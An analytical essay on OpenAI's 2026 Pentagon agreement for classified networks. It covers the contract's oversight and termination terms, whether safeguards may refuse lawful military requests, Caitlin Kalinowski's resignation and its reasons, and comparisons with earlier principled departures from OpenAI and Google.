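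Contract records that Biddle obtained confirm part of this plan. Under a document dated 27 February, OpenAI's engineers help government staff set up and use the system, and may work in "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations. Their main job is therefore to help the military. An engineer who discovered a violation by the unit they were helping would have to report it to someone at OpenAI with a clearance, who would then have to persuade the company to act. The engineer could not lawfully share classified details with the public or with colleagues who lacked clearances.

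The same document has a "System Oversight" section, which may set out what OpenAI's staff can see and whom they can tell, but the government redacted all of it. Biddle found no such section in the released Google and xAI papers. This could mean that OpenAI negotiated more oversight than those companies did, but Biddle was still waiting for their contracts for classified networks.

"In the loop" could mean that researchers approve sensitive uses, or only that they help improve the safeguards. Altman's remarks to employees in early March suggest a limited role. According to Tillipman, he told them, "You do not get to make operational decisions." Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript* reports that OpenAI would maintain the safety stack and otherwise mostly advise. An engineer could presumably warn that a model was unreliable at choosing targets, but the Pentagon did not want the company's opinion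 on whether an attack was a good idea.

### Ending the contract

OpenAI said it could terminate the contract if the government violated the terms, though it did not expect that to happen. Termination would come only after the forbidden use had taken place. OpenAI would have to learn of the violation, and its leaders would have to decide that it justified withdrawing the models from every user, including those who had followed the rules.

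The strength of this right depends partly on the type of contract. Under ordinary federal procurement rules, a contractor usually has to keep working during a dispute and seek compensation later. Those rules don't automatically apply to an "other transaction agreement", in which the parties negotiate their own dispute procedure. Tillipman noted in March that OpenAI had not identified the type of contract. In the records that Biddle published in September, the classified deployment is an amendment to the 2025 prototype contract, which was an other transaction agreement. OpenAI could therefore have negotiated either a strong right to leave or a weak one. The public can't check how much notice OpenAI must give, whether the Pentagon may correct a violation first, or who settles a disagreement.

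Vague wording makes it riskier for OpenAI to terminate the agreement. If OpenAI withdrew its models over the Tulsa search and a court then ruled that the search was not "surveillance", OpenAI might have broken the agreement. OpenAI also generally couldn't sue over the constitutional rights of the people in the data, as Tillipman explained in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). It could only claim that the government had broken its agreement with OpenAI.

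The government might not let OpenAI withdraw, either. According to Tillipman, The Washington Post reported that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep the model until a replacement was ready. OpenAI could face the same response once commanders depended on its models.

### Whether the safeguards may refuse a lawful request

In Washington Technology, Tillipman asked: "If the safety stack blocks a lawful use, which provision controls?" The argument that OpenAI's safeguards must give way has four steps:

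1. The contract lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes".
2. Some uses that cross OpenAI's red lines are lawful, at least in the Pentagon's view.
3. A safeguard that blocks such a use takes away something the contract grants.
4. Unless another term gives OpenAI that power, the Pentagon can demand that it remove the safeguard.

The first step quotes the published text. OpenAI disputed the second step as it applies to surveillance, but the Defense Intelligence Agency's purchases of phone location data show that OpenAI can't rely on the law to rule out everything most people would call mass surveillance.

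OpenAI has a better answer to the third and fourth steps. Permission to use a product for any lawful purpose doesn't guarantee that the product will do every lawful task. Someone who buys a truck may drive it wherever the law allows, but can't make the manufacturer remove its speed limiter. On this view, the Pentagon agreed to use the system with OpenAI's safeguards included. According to Tom's Guide, Altman repeated after the signing that the government could not force a model to do a task the model refused.

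The published permission also requires the Pentagon's use to be consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols", and OpenAI could argue that its safety stack is one of these. Howard and Versweyveld were doubtful because they thought no such protocols existed yet and the military could probably write them itself.

The same issue helps explain why Anthropic fought over wording. According to thezvi, both sides in those talks believed that an "all lawful use" clause would make it illegal to build a safety stack that deliberately refused lawful and otherwise safe requests. thezvi did not vouch for that legal opinion. If it is right, a company needs a written ban before its safeguards can refuse such requests. The 2 March amendment gave OpenAI one for surveillance, so a classifier that stops an officer from using purchased data to track an American would be enforcing the contract.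 OpenAI has a less clear basis for blocking requests to direct autonomous weapons, because that ban applies only where some other rule requires human control.

The Pentagon's own documents partly support the doubters. In his January memorandum, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. Tillipman thought this could reasonably cover technical safeguards as well as contract terms. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed a more explicit clause that would prohibit AI systems from refusing work because of a vendor's "discretionary policies".

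The phrase "minimal refusal rates", which Biddle found in a contract document, is more ambiguous. The document used it to define "OpenAI Mission Models", which the company was to test and refine for national security work. OpenAI said the document was a draft and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. If so, the episode helps OpenAI's case, because the Pentagon asked for more compliant models and dropped the request when OpenAI objected.

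The government's handling of the document leaves some doubt about whether it was the signed version. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that it was. Hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told Biddle to disregard the confirmation. A Pentagon spokesperson later said the phrase was not in any active contract with the company. The 27 February version has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted its text, so the public can't see what replaced the phrase.

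A military version of ChatGPT could have safeguards and still refuse fewer requests than the public version. The public version refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize targets for drone strikes. A military can lawfully do that work, so a useful military version might have to refuse less often even if it kept every red line.

OpenAI's interpretation is plausible on the published text, because the clause describes what the Pentagon "may" do with the system, not what the system must do. But the terms that would settle the question are unpublished, and bargaining power may matter more than the legal answer. Altman hoped that OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to want them "even if our safety stack annoys them", according to Tillipman. He also expected at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want."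 If OpenAI refused a task, the Pentagon could give it to xAI's model without challenging OpenAI's right to refuse. The refusal would then keep OpenAI's technology out of the task without making the people affected any safer.

### Whether the contract fixes the law at signing

OpenAI's claim that later changes in law can't loosen the agreement also depends on three conditions. The contract has to refer to particular laws and policies, those references have to be to the versions in force at signing, and the government has to remain bound by those versions after the rules change.

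The contract does name laws and policies, but the second step is much weaker, since only the weapons directive has a full date. A user on X asked Mulligan whether the Pentagon took "applicable law" to mean the law as it stood at signing. She replied that this was what "we intended it to mean", which describes OpenAI's intention but doesn't show that the Pentagon shared it.

Howard and Versweyveld argued that the wording supports the opposite reading. Courts normally judge whether an action under a contract is lawful by the law in force at the time of the action. Parties who want to fix the law as of a certain date can write a "freezing clause", found mainly in international investment agreements. Nobody would need such a clause if "applicable law" already meant the law at signing. Experts they consulted could not recall seeing one in a government procurement contract. They also thought the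 dated sentence about the directive only described Pentagon policy and did not promise to follow it. *All Lawful Use*, an analysis on the blog Astral Codex Ten, likewise concluded that contract law doesn't usually work as Mulligan described.

Tillipman was more cautious in Washington Technology. She thought the date suggested the parties had a specific version of the directive in mind, but she said the answer depended on unpublished wording, such as whether the contract adopts the rules "as in effect on" a certain day.

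Howard and Versweyveld doubted that a court would enforce a freezing clause, even if OpenAI did obtain one. They cited the sovereign acts doctrine, under which the government isn't liable when its public and general acts affect its own contracts. Their doubt goes further than their examples justify, because the Pentagon can legally keep a promise that is stricter than the law. In the *Winstar* case, Congress was free to change the banking rules, but the Supreme Court still held the government liable for breaking its promises to the savings banks.

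A freezing clause might therefore entitle OpenAI to damages without letting it stop the use. To stop the use, OpenAI would have to keep its safeguards at the February 2026 standards, and it would again need the right to refuse a request that had since become lawful.

### Comparison with Anthropic's safeguards

OpenAI claimed its agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". The company said other AI companies had reduced or removed their technical safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies.

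If thezvi's public and private sources are right, Anthropic backed the red lines in its contract with technical safeguards. Claude Gov refused some requests, and separate classifiers could block requests or flag them for later analysis. Anthropic also had engineers working with the government. SiliconANGLE (2026) also reported that Anthropic had built guardrails into its models to block the uses it prohibited. thezvi knew of no complaint that Claude Gov had refused a request it should have accepted, so these safeguards don't seem to have made it less useful to the military.

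OpenAI may still have gained something Anthropic lacked. thezvi did not know whether Anthropic's contract guaranteed its right to run safeguards or the Pentagon merely allowed them. OpenAI also said it could keep updating its classifiers, whereas Anthropic had no access to its models once they were running on classified systems. That would be an advantage, but Michael's warning about corrupted updates makes it surprising that the Pentagon would grant it. Tillipman (2026) argued that OpenAI's control of the technology might limit the Pentagon more than the written restrictions Anthropic wanted.

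Anthropic's safeguards had clearer legal support, however. According to thezvi, Anthropic's existing contract had no "all lawful use" clause, so Claude Gov could refuse a prohibited use without contradicting a broader permission. OpenAI may have better technical controls, but its published terms give it a weaker basis for using them to block a request the Pentagon considers lawful.

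## The resignation of 7 March 2026 and her stated reasons

Other OpenAI employees had objected in public before Kalinowski did. On 26 February, the day before the agreement, employees of OpenAI and Google began signing an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked the leaders of both companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for "autonomously killing people without human oversight", according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The Decoder reported that more than 100 of Google's AI employees separately wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits on its Gemini models.

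### Protest by staff

The open letter had more than 200 signatures on 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and nearly 900 by 10 March, according to Fortune (2026). These totals are a poor measure of opinion inside OpenAI. When Engadget counted just over 450 names, almost 400 belonged to Google employees. Anyone who signed before Friday night was objecting only to the Pentagon's demands, because OpenAI had not yet announced its agreement.

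After the announcement, some OpenAI employees criticized the agreement itself. Research scientist Aidan McLaughlin wrote on X that he personally didn't think the deal was "worth it". The post received almost half a million views, according to Nolan. According to Gold's CNN report, *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal*, Jasmine Wang, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, wanted "independent legal counsel" to analyze the 2 March amendment. Wang then reposted legal opinions for and against the new wording.

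An anonymous employee told CNN that many colleagues accepted that the government needed help from AI companies to compete with China, but felt that OpenAI had rushed such an important contract. By this account, Kalinowski's complaint about haste was already common inside the company when she made it. But Noam Brown, a leading OpenAI researcher, publicly backed the revised terms, The Decoder reported. Other employees were annoyed that outsiders were treating Anthropic as heroic even though it had worked with the Pentagon and Palantir for years.

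Protest continued after Kalinowski left. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the government. Fortune reported on 10 March that OpenAI had lost "at least one staffer" over the controversy, and named only Kalinowski.

### Management's answers

Altman, Mulligan and Barak answered questions on X during the weekend after the announcement. They also tried to calm employees, according to The Information. Altman said he was surprised that so many critics trusted unelected technology executives more than officials who answer to Congress and the voters, Kahn reported. This is a reasonable argument about who should decide how the military uses AI, but whether OpenAI should have thought for longer before agreeing to supply the Pentagon is a separate question.

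When asked about purchased data, Mulligan wrote, "We can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets", but said the contract did prohibit mass domestic surveillance. By Monday night OpenAI had announced an amendment that explicitly mentioned such data. The amendment doesn't strictly contradict Mulligan, since it limits what the Pentagon may do with OpenAI's models and can't stop an agency from buying data for other purposes. Still, within three days of signing, OpenAI obtained a protection it had either not asked for or not won beforehand. Axios reported that Altman approached Michael to rework the contract.

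When he announced the change, Altman said that the technology wasn't ready for many uses and that OpenAI did not yet fully understand what safeguards it needed, according to The Decoder. He planned to work out these issues with the Pentagon step by step.

At a company meeting on Tuesday 3 March, Altman repeated that rushing the deal out had been a "mistake", according to Gold. But he gave employees no role in judging military operations. He said they might think the strike on Iran was good and the invasion of Venezuela bad, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", a source told ABC News, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’* (2026). The reports of the meeting don't mention any new procedure for approving future agreements, which a complaint about governance would call for.

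### Public reaction

Some ChatGPT users joined a boycott known as QuitGPT, according to The American Bazaar (2026). The best figures on what users did are estimates from the app research firm Sensor Tower, published in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). On Saturday 28 February, the number of Americans who removed the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before. One-star reviews rose 775% the same day and passed 5,000 on Monday, when Americans also downloaded Claude more often than ChatGPT for the first time.

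These percentages make the loss of users look larger than it probably was. Lee doesn't say how many people removed the app, and if few people normally do, four times as many could still be a small number. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but Sunday's figure was only 2% below the previous week's. Visits to the ChatGPT website fell more, by 17%, but the comparison was with a Monday, so part of that drop may be the normal difference between a working day and a weekend. Worldwide, daily users of the app rose 3% on Monday 2 March. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's.

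Morning Consult polled 2,200 American adults from 6 to 8 March on the principles behind the dispute. The poll was for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group whose president is Carson, the former Army general counsel who had criticized the agreement (Rocco 2026, *New Poll*). Nearly three-quarters of respondents supported requiring a human operator's approval before a military AI system can take a life, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026). Sixty-two percent said the government should not be allowed to use AI to continuously track Americans' communications and movements, while 24% said it should.

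Respondents were less sure what the government should do when a company refuses such uses. 41% said it should negotiate limits or safeguards, 31% weren't sure, 16% would ban the company from doing business in the country, and 12% would require it to allow the uses.

The poll question closest to Kalinowski's objection to surveillance appears in a memo by ITIF (2026), a technology think tank. In that poll, 70% thought that AI monitoring of Americans without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports a third survey, of 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March, in which nearly half sided with Anthropic over Hegseth.

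These results show wide support for limits like the ones Kalinowski named, but they don't show that the public agreed with her about OpenAI, because the questions did not test the wording of its agreement. Like her phrase, the question about lethal force doesn't specify whether a person must approve each attack.

### Her posts

Kalinowski posted the same statement on X and LinkedIn on Saturday 7 March. She began by saying that she had resigned, that she cared about the robotics team and that "This wasn't an easy call." She then wrote that "AI has an important role in national security", so she was not objecting to all military work.

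She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She ended by saying, "This was about principle, not people." She had "deep respect for Sam [Altman] and the team" and was proud of what they had built together.

The statement doesn't mention the Pentagon or the agreement, but its timing made the connection obvious, and she soon confirmed it in a reply to another post on X. "To be clear," she wrote, "my issue is that the announcement was rushed without the guardrails defined." She called this "a governance concern first and foremost" and said such matters were "too important for deals or announcements to be rushed", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI robotics lead Caitlin Kalinowski quits in response to Pentagon deal*.

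Kalinowski's criticism is better understood as covering the decision to sign the agreement as well as its presentation. The first sentence of the reply could be read as a complaint only that OpenAI presented a sound agreement too early, but the last sentence applies to "deals" as well as announcements. Her original post was also about deliberation, which happens before a company commits itself. Her criticism therefore goes further than Altman's admission of haste, which could be about the announcement only.

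By "governance" she presumably meant how OpenAI makes such decisions, including who has to review the terms and what they must settle before the company commits. She didn't describe the procedure she wanted or say who had been left out. The words "first and foremost" allow for a second concern. She probably had views about surveillance and autonomous weapons too, since she named them when she could have complained about haste in general.

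She also wrote that she was "taking a little time" but remained focused on "building responsible physical AI", Michigan Public reported. Physical AI is AI in machines that act in the real world, such as robots, so she planned to stay in her field.

### What the headlines added

Several outlets attributed a stronger accusation to Kalinowski than the one she made, including eWeek in *OpenAI Robotics Leader Resigns, Says Ethical ‘Lines’ Were Crossed in Pentagon Deal* (2026). She wrote that the lines deserved more deliberation, not that anyone had crossed them. The article's text was more accurate than its headline, reporting that she thought the company had moved too quickly.

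The summary above Outlook Business' *OpenAI Robotics Chief Caitlin Kalinowski Resigns Over "Rushed" Pentagon Defense Deal* said she had warned that the deal "lacks guardrails against domestic surveillance and lethal autonomy". This is closer to her words, but it presents her complaint about timing as a claim about the contract's terms. She said that OpenAI had not defined the guardrails when it announced the deal. She did not say that the agreement still lacked them on 7 March or that it permitted either use.

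Readers could still fairly infer that she had doubts about the terms. If she had been certain that the agreement ruled out both uses, she would have had less reason to resign over the time spent discussing them. But the headlines presented this inference about her beliefs as something she had said.

The same summary wrongly says that Kalinowski called the agreement "opportunistic". Altman used that word in his message of 2 March, five days before she resigned, and Goldman's report on the resignation correctly attributes it to him. The mistake probably arose because many articles about Kalinowski also quoted Altman's admission. Her posts don't contain the word, and an accusation of opportunism would have fit poorly with her statement that the matter was not about people.

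### Her complaint after the 2 March amendment

When Kalinowski wrote that OpenAI had announced the deal without defining the guardrails, the company had already published some contract language and announced an amendment to it. Her posts don't mention the amendment or show whether she approved of it.

On one view, the amendment had largely resolved Kalinowski's objections. It directly addressed the first of her two lines, and Bullock, the LawAI researcher, called it "a significant improvement over the previous language with respect to surveillance". Altman had also apologized for the rush. If she wanted OpenAI to slow down and define its limits, she had seen it admit the mistake and revise the terms within days. She wrote in the past tense, about deliberation the issues "got" and an announcement that "was rushed", which would fit a complaint about an error OpenAI had since corrected.

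On the other view, the amendment proved her point. OpenAI had to reopen a central term of a national security contract three days after announcing it, under heavy criticism from outside and inside the company. The Pentagon also seems to have given up little by agreeing to the change. A Pentagon official told Axios that the added language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". If so, a few more days of negotiation before the announcement might have produced the same text. OpenAI could reply that the public criticism persuaded the Pentagon, and that the company could not have won the change in private.

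The second process was almost as fast as the first. OpenAI announced the new language before the parties had formally signed it, Axios reported, and employees were still asking for independent lawyers to read the whole contract.

The second view is more convincing, mainly because of weapons. Bullock said the amendment "does not address autonomous weapons concerns, nor does it claim to." So by the day Kalinowski resigned, the contract had gained no new language on autonomous weapons, one of the two lines she named. Even on surveillance, better wording could repair the contract but not replace the discussion she thought OpenAI should have had before signing.

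Altman defended the amendment by comparing it to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing its technology in stages and correcting problems along the way. He wrote that "we will continue to learn and refine as we go". This practice helps because no company can foresee every use of a new system, and critics did find a gap in the surveillance clause that OpenAI then tried to close. But it depends on people noticing errors and on the company being able to undo them. Critics could find the gap because OpenAI had published the text. They would have much less chance of noticing a misuse on a classified network, and nobody can undo a mistaken killing. For uses like these, Kalinowski's demand that the company define the limits first is stronger.

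### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI confirmed the resignation and sent the same statement to several news organizations. It said the agreement "creates a workable path for responsible national security uses of AI" and made clear the company's red lines, "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons". The company acknowledged that people had "strong views" and promised to continue discussions with employees, government, civil society and communities around the world.

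Taken literally, OpenAI's two red lines are stricter than Kalinowski's. She objected to surveillance without judicial oversight, while OpenAI ruled out all domestic surveillance. OpenAI also ruled out autonomous weapons even if a human authorizes them, whereas her objection was to lethal autonomy without human authorization. A contract that matched OpenAI's statement would have kept the models out of both uses she named. However, the published contract language is narrower, especially on weapons, where the ban applies only if some other rule requires human control.

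The statement also did not respond to her main complaint, which was about how OpenAI had reached the agreement. It defended the agreement itself, but did not say who had reviewed the terms or whether the company would handle the next agreement differently. OpenAI offered further discussion only after it had signed, when employees could affect the terms only through another amendment. Altman had already conceded five days earlier that the company had rushed, so OpenAI may have seen no need to do so again.

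OpenAI told Engadget that it had no plans to replace Kalinowski (*OpenAI's robotics hardware lead resigns following deal with the Department of Defense*, 2026). On 9 March, OpenAI corrected reports that she had led all its robotics work.

### The interview of 17 May 2026

Kalinowski gave a fuller explanation ten weeks later on Lenny's Podcast, an interview program about technology products. Most of the episode is about hardware, and she spent only two or three of its approximately 100 minutes on her departure. *Why we’re at the beginning of the AI hardware boom* (Rachitsky, 2026) includes a transcript. The host, Lenny Rachitsky, told her the resignation post had drawn seven million views. She said she had published it because the news "was going to get reported on" anyway.

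Her reasons were consistent with those she gave in March. She objected to how fast OpenAI had made the decision, to its governance and to the "lack of defined guardrails" when it announced the deal. She again praised OpenAI's executives, many of whom she called friends, and said she had looked for a "third path" between going along with a company's decision and attacking the company when leaving.

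She also explained why she resigned after Altman had admitted the mistake and changed the contract, which the posts had left open. "I couldn't continue to work there," she said, "because you don't know what's going to happen next time." Her concern was about how OpenAI would make future decisions, so the amendment could not have satisfied it, however well drafted. She hoped her departure would make it easier for others to talk about their own boundaries and hold to them.

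In March she had named surveillance and lethal autonomy, but in her May answer she mentioned neither and spoke only about how OpenAI had made the decision. She also judged the decision more harshly. In March she wrote that the issues deserved more deliberation, whereas in May she said that a person can disagree with friends and feel that what they did "isn't good and isn't right". Her answer was short, and Rachitsky did not ask about the contract's wording or the amendment, so the omission does not show that she had stopped caring about the two uses.

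Elsewhere in the interview she made clear that she did not oppose weapons in general. She wanted the United States to invest "a lot more in drones than in aircraft carriers" and to rebuild its manufacturing for its security. She called Palmer Luckey, who founded Oculus and then the weapons maker Anduril, a friend, and thought the country needed many more companies like Anduril. But she was stricter about her own career, saying, "I've chosen not to work for companies that create lethal technology." She did not connect this rule to OpenAI, so it is unclear whether it contributed to her resignation. She also did not explain how much autonomy she would accept in the drones she wanted the country to build.

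Her remarks about engineering may help explain her views on the agreement, although she did not draw the connection herself. Software developers can test and correct their code every day, she said, but a hardware team can build its complete design only four or five times before mass production. It therefore has to define its goals early, write them down and change them as little as possible. Someone with twenty years of that training might well be uneasy about a company that signed an agreement and planned to refine the safeguards later.

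She also praised two executives she had worked for. She admired Altman for pushing her to think on a much larger scale, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta for running clear reviews, in which leaders read long technical reports, understood the trade-offs and then decided. Her description of those reviews is the closest she came to saying how a company should make decisions, but she was talking about hardware products, not military contracts.

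She did not say in her posts or the interview whether she had read the contract, whether she had raised her objections with Altman before resigning, or who she thought should have reviewed the terms. When Rachitsky jokingly asked what OpenAI's robotics team was building, she replied that people in her position "can't talk about anything internal".

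## How her exit compares with earlier resignations of principle

Others had left OpenAI on principle before Kalinowski, and most of them revealed about as little of its internal affairs as she did. Their objections differed from hers, though, and at least one of them knowingly risked most of his family's wealth. Of all these exits, his most clearly led to a change at the company.

### Five earlier departures from OpenAI

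Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 with several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. They published no detailed complaint at the time. In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own. He denied the common story that they had left over OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. He objected to the company's direction, not to one decision. The group's exit had the largest consequences of any of these resignations because they founded a competitor, which few people who resign can do, and that competitor later refused the Pentagon's terms.

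Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned in April 2024. That June, he wrote that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would "behave responsibly" in building AGI. He had expected the company to invest much more in safety research as its models improved, but thought it never did. In 2023 he had urged Altman to "pivot to safety", and he said Altman seemed to agree but little changed. He objected mostly to what OpenAI was doing, but he had also stopped trusting its leaders to act on what they told him.

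Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, days after the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, announced his own departure. The two had led the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than humans. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Leike was in a better position to know the facts than Kalinowski, because he was describing a long disagreement about his own field, while she objected to one decision outside hers.

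OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team the week Leike resigned and moved its work into other research groups. Nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI left over the several months to August, by Kokotajlo's count in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). Leike's resignation drew attention to the problem he described, but OpenAI ended up with fewer people working on it.

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's executives and board on their readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 on much friendlier terms. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he gave three reasons: the limits on what he could publish had "become too much", he wanted to be less biased, and he had already told the company most of what he thought it needed to do. He also wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and thought OpenAI's leaders would agree. OpenAI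 split up his team. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with him, left soon afterward because she no longer saw a place there for her kind of work.

Zoë Hitzig's exit is the closest to Kalinowski's in time and in reasoning. Hitzig had spent two years at OpenAI working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. She left on 9 February 2026 because the company had begun putting ads in ChatGPT, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She said users had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, creating what she called an "archive of human candor", and she worried that advertisers could use it to manipulate them. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself, just as Kalinowski did not think military work was.

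OpenAI had promised to keep advertising separate from ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig thought OpenAI would probably keep this promise in its first advertisements, but she did not trust it to do so once it depended on the revenue. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* presents this distrust as her main point. Kalinowski gave a similar reason in May for leaving even after the amendment. Neither woman thought a good rule was enough if the company could later abandon it. Unlike Kalinowski, Hitzig also proposed remedies, such as independent oversight of how OpenAI uses personal data.

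### What OpenAI let former employees say

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company. The journalist Kelsey Piper obtained a copy and reported in Vox that it lasted for life and that signers could not even acknowledge it existed, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. People who refused to sign stood to lose their vested equity, the company stake they had already earned. Kokotajlo understood that he had 60 days to sign, but in two cases that Piper reviewed, the papers expired after seven days.

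Kokotajlo refused to sign. He estimated that the equity made up at least 85% of his family's net worth, and Time put its value at about $2 million. His refusal mattered because people who had signed could not discuss the terms, which made it hard for outsiders to learn why former employees were so quiet.

Within about a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI gave up the policy. On 23 May it told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Quartz reported that OpenAI also removed the clause from its standard exit papers and released people who had already signed, unless OpenAI had also agreed not to criticize them. Kokotajlo's resignation changed how OpenAI treated departing employees, but not its investment in safety, which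 he had resigned over.

Altman apologized for the equity provision and said that he "did not know this was happening and i should have". Leaked documents showed that he and other executives had signed papers containing such provisions, according to Gizmodo. His signature does not prove that he knew, because executives do sign long documents without reading every clause. Todor Markov, one of twelve former employees who filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2025, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the exit terms, Fortune (2025) reported. Markov by then worked at Anthropic, a competitor. He could make the accusation publicly because OpenAI had dropped its ban on criticism.

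The 2024 change did not end employees' duty of confidentiality, which covers private information, not opinions. Kokotajlo refused to sign anything when he left, but he still had to keep the secrets he had agreed to keep when he was hired. Under the standard 2026 terms, Kalinowski could say, without risking her vested equity, that OpenAI had rushed the Pentagon agreement, but she could not publish a draft of the contract or describe a private meeting about it. If part of the contract was classified, criminal law would also restrict her. OpenAI could have negotiated special terms with her, but nothing public suggests that it did, so there is no reason to think she was required to praise Altman.

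Confidentiality also explains why these protests often lack detail. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the people who spoke out in 2024 for giving few specifics. In June of that year, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former AI employees signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many risks of AI are not yet illegal. Under the Pentagon agreement, an employee who saw the military identify people from purchased location data might be watching something the government considers lawful, and so could not count on whistleblower protection for revealing it.

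### Project Maven in 2018 and Google in 2026

The closest military precedent comes from Google, which in 2018 was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, a program that used AI to classify objects and people in drone footage. Many employees first heard of the work in late February. By May, about a dozen employees were resigning in protest and nearly 4,000 had signed an internal petition asking Google to cancel the contract and refuse future military work, according to Gizmodo (2018).

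Some protesters thought that humans, not algorithms, should do potentially lethal work, and that Google should stay out of it. Others complained that executives had become less open and that a promised ethics policy had not appeared. One employee said the ethical concerns "should have been addressed before we entered this contract". Kalinowski said almost the same thing about OpenAI eight years later. Google replied that its software only flagged images for a human to review and would save people from tedious work.

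The most successful protest of this kind removed Google from one Pentagon program, Maven, for several years. In June 2018, Google decided not to pursue further work on Maven, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), and published AI principles that ruled out weapons. The Pentagon continued the program with other suppliers, which now include OpenAI, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025.

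Kalinowski's resignation had no comparable effect, probably for several reasons. She left alone, while the Google employees acted together with the support of thousands of colleagues. They made a specific demand, whereas she asked for more deliberation on a decision OpenAI had already made. Google could also meet the demand by letting a contract run out, while OpenAI would have had to withdraw from a new agreement with a department that had just designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. OpenAI had also already made its most obvious concession by amending its surveillance terms five days before she resigned.

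Google's experience in 2026 suggests that the political climate mattered more than the protesters' tactics. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that about 600 employees opposed a new agreement to put Google's AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. Google signed it anyway in April, although it had made the opposite choice when it faced a similar objection before. Under the terms, the models can be used for "any lawful government purpose" but should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The comparison isn't perfect, because 600 is far fewer than 4,000 and Google had grown a great deal.

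At least three researchers then left Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, partly or wholly over the company's military work. Alex Turner resigned after months of internal opposition. According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a BBC report, Andreas Kirsch left in October, saying that Google seemed to have no right to control or veto the Pentagon's use of its AI and knew little about how the Pentagon deployed it. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, stopped working the day after Google announced the agreement, using sick leave and holiday until she left on 20 October. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she also objected to Google's work for Israel's military. Liguori said that she was in principle barred from ever criticizing Google, but she spoke anyway because she did not consider stating facts to be criticism. If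 she is right about her terms, leaving Google in 2026 restricted what employees could say, much as leaving OpenAI had before May 2024.

OpenAI saw no public wave of resignations like the one at Google in 2018. As of early December 2026, Kalinowski appears to be the only person who publicly gave the February agreement as a reason for leaving. Protesters had urged others to follow her, chanting "Quit your job!" and writing it in chalk on the street, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. Some employees may have left over the agreement without saying so, while others who left that year mainly did so for new jobs.

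The table compares the main cases.

| Who left | Main objection | Process or content | Inside information offered | Known cost or limit | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders, 2020–21 | OpenAI's direction | Mostly content | Little at the time | Senior jobs | They built a rival company |
| Google staff, 2018 | Work on drone footage | Both | Accounts of internal debate, mostly anonymous | Their jobs | Google declined further Maven work |
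| Kokotajlo, April 2024 | Too little safety research | Mostly content | The exit terms | Risked about $2 million | OpenAI dropped the exit terms |
| Leike, May 2024 | Products put before safety | Both | His team's trouble getting computing power | A senior job | OpenAI dissolved his team |
| Brundage, October 2024 | Limits on publishing and independence | Mostly his own working conditions | His view that no lab was ready for AGI | Some access to information | OpenAI split up his team |
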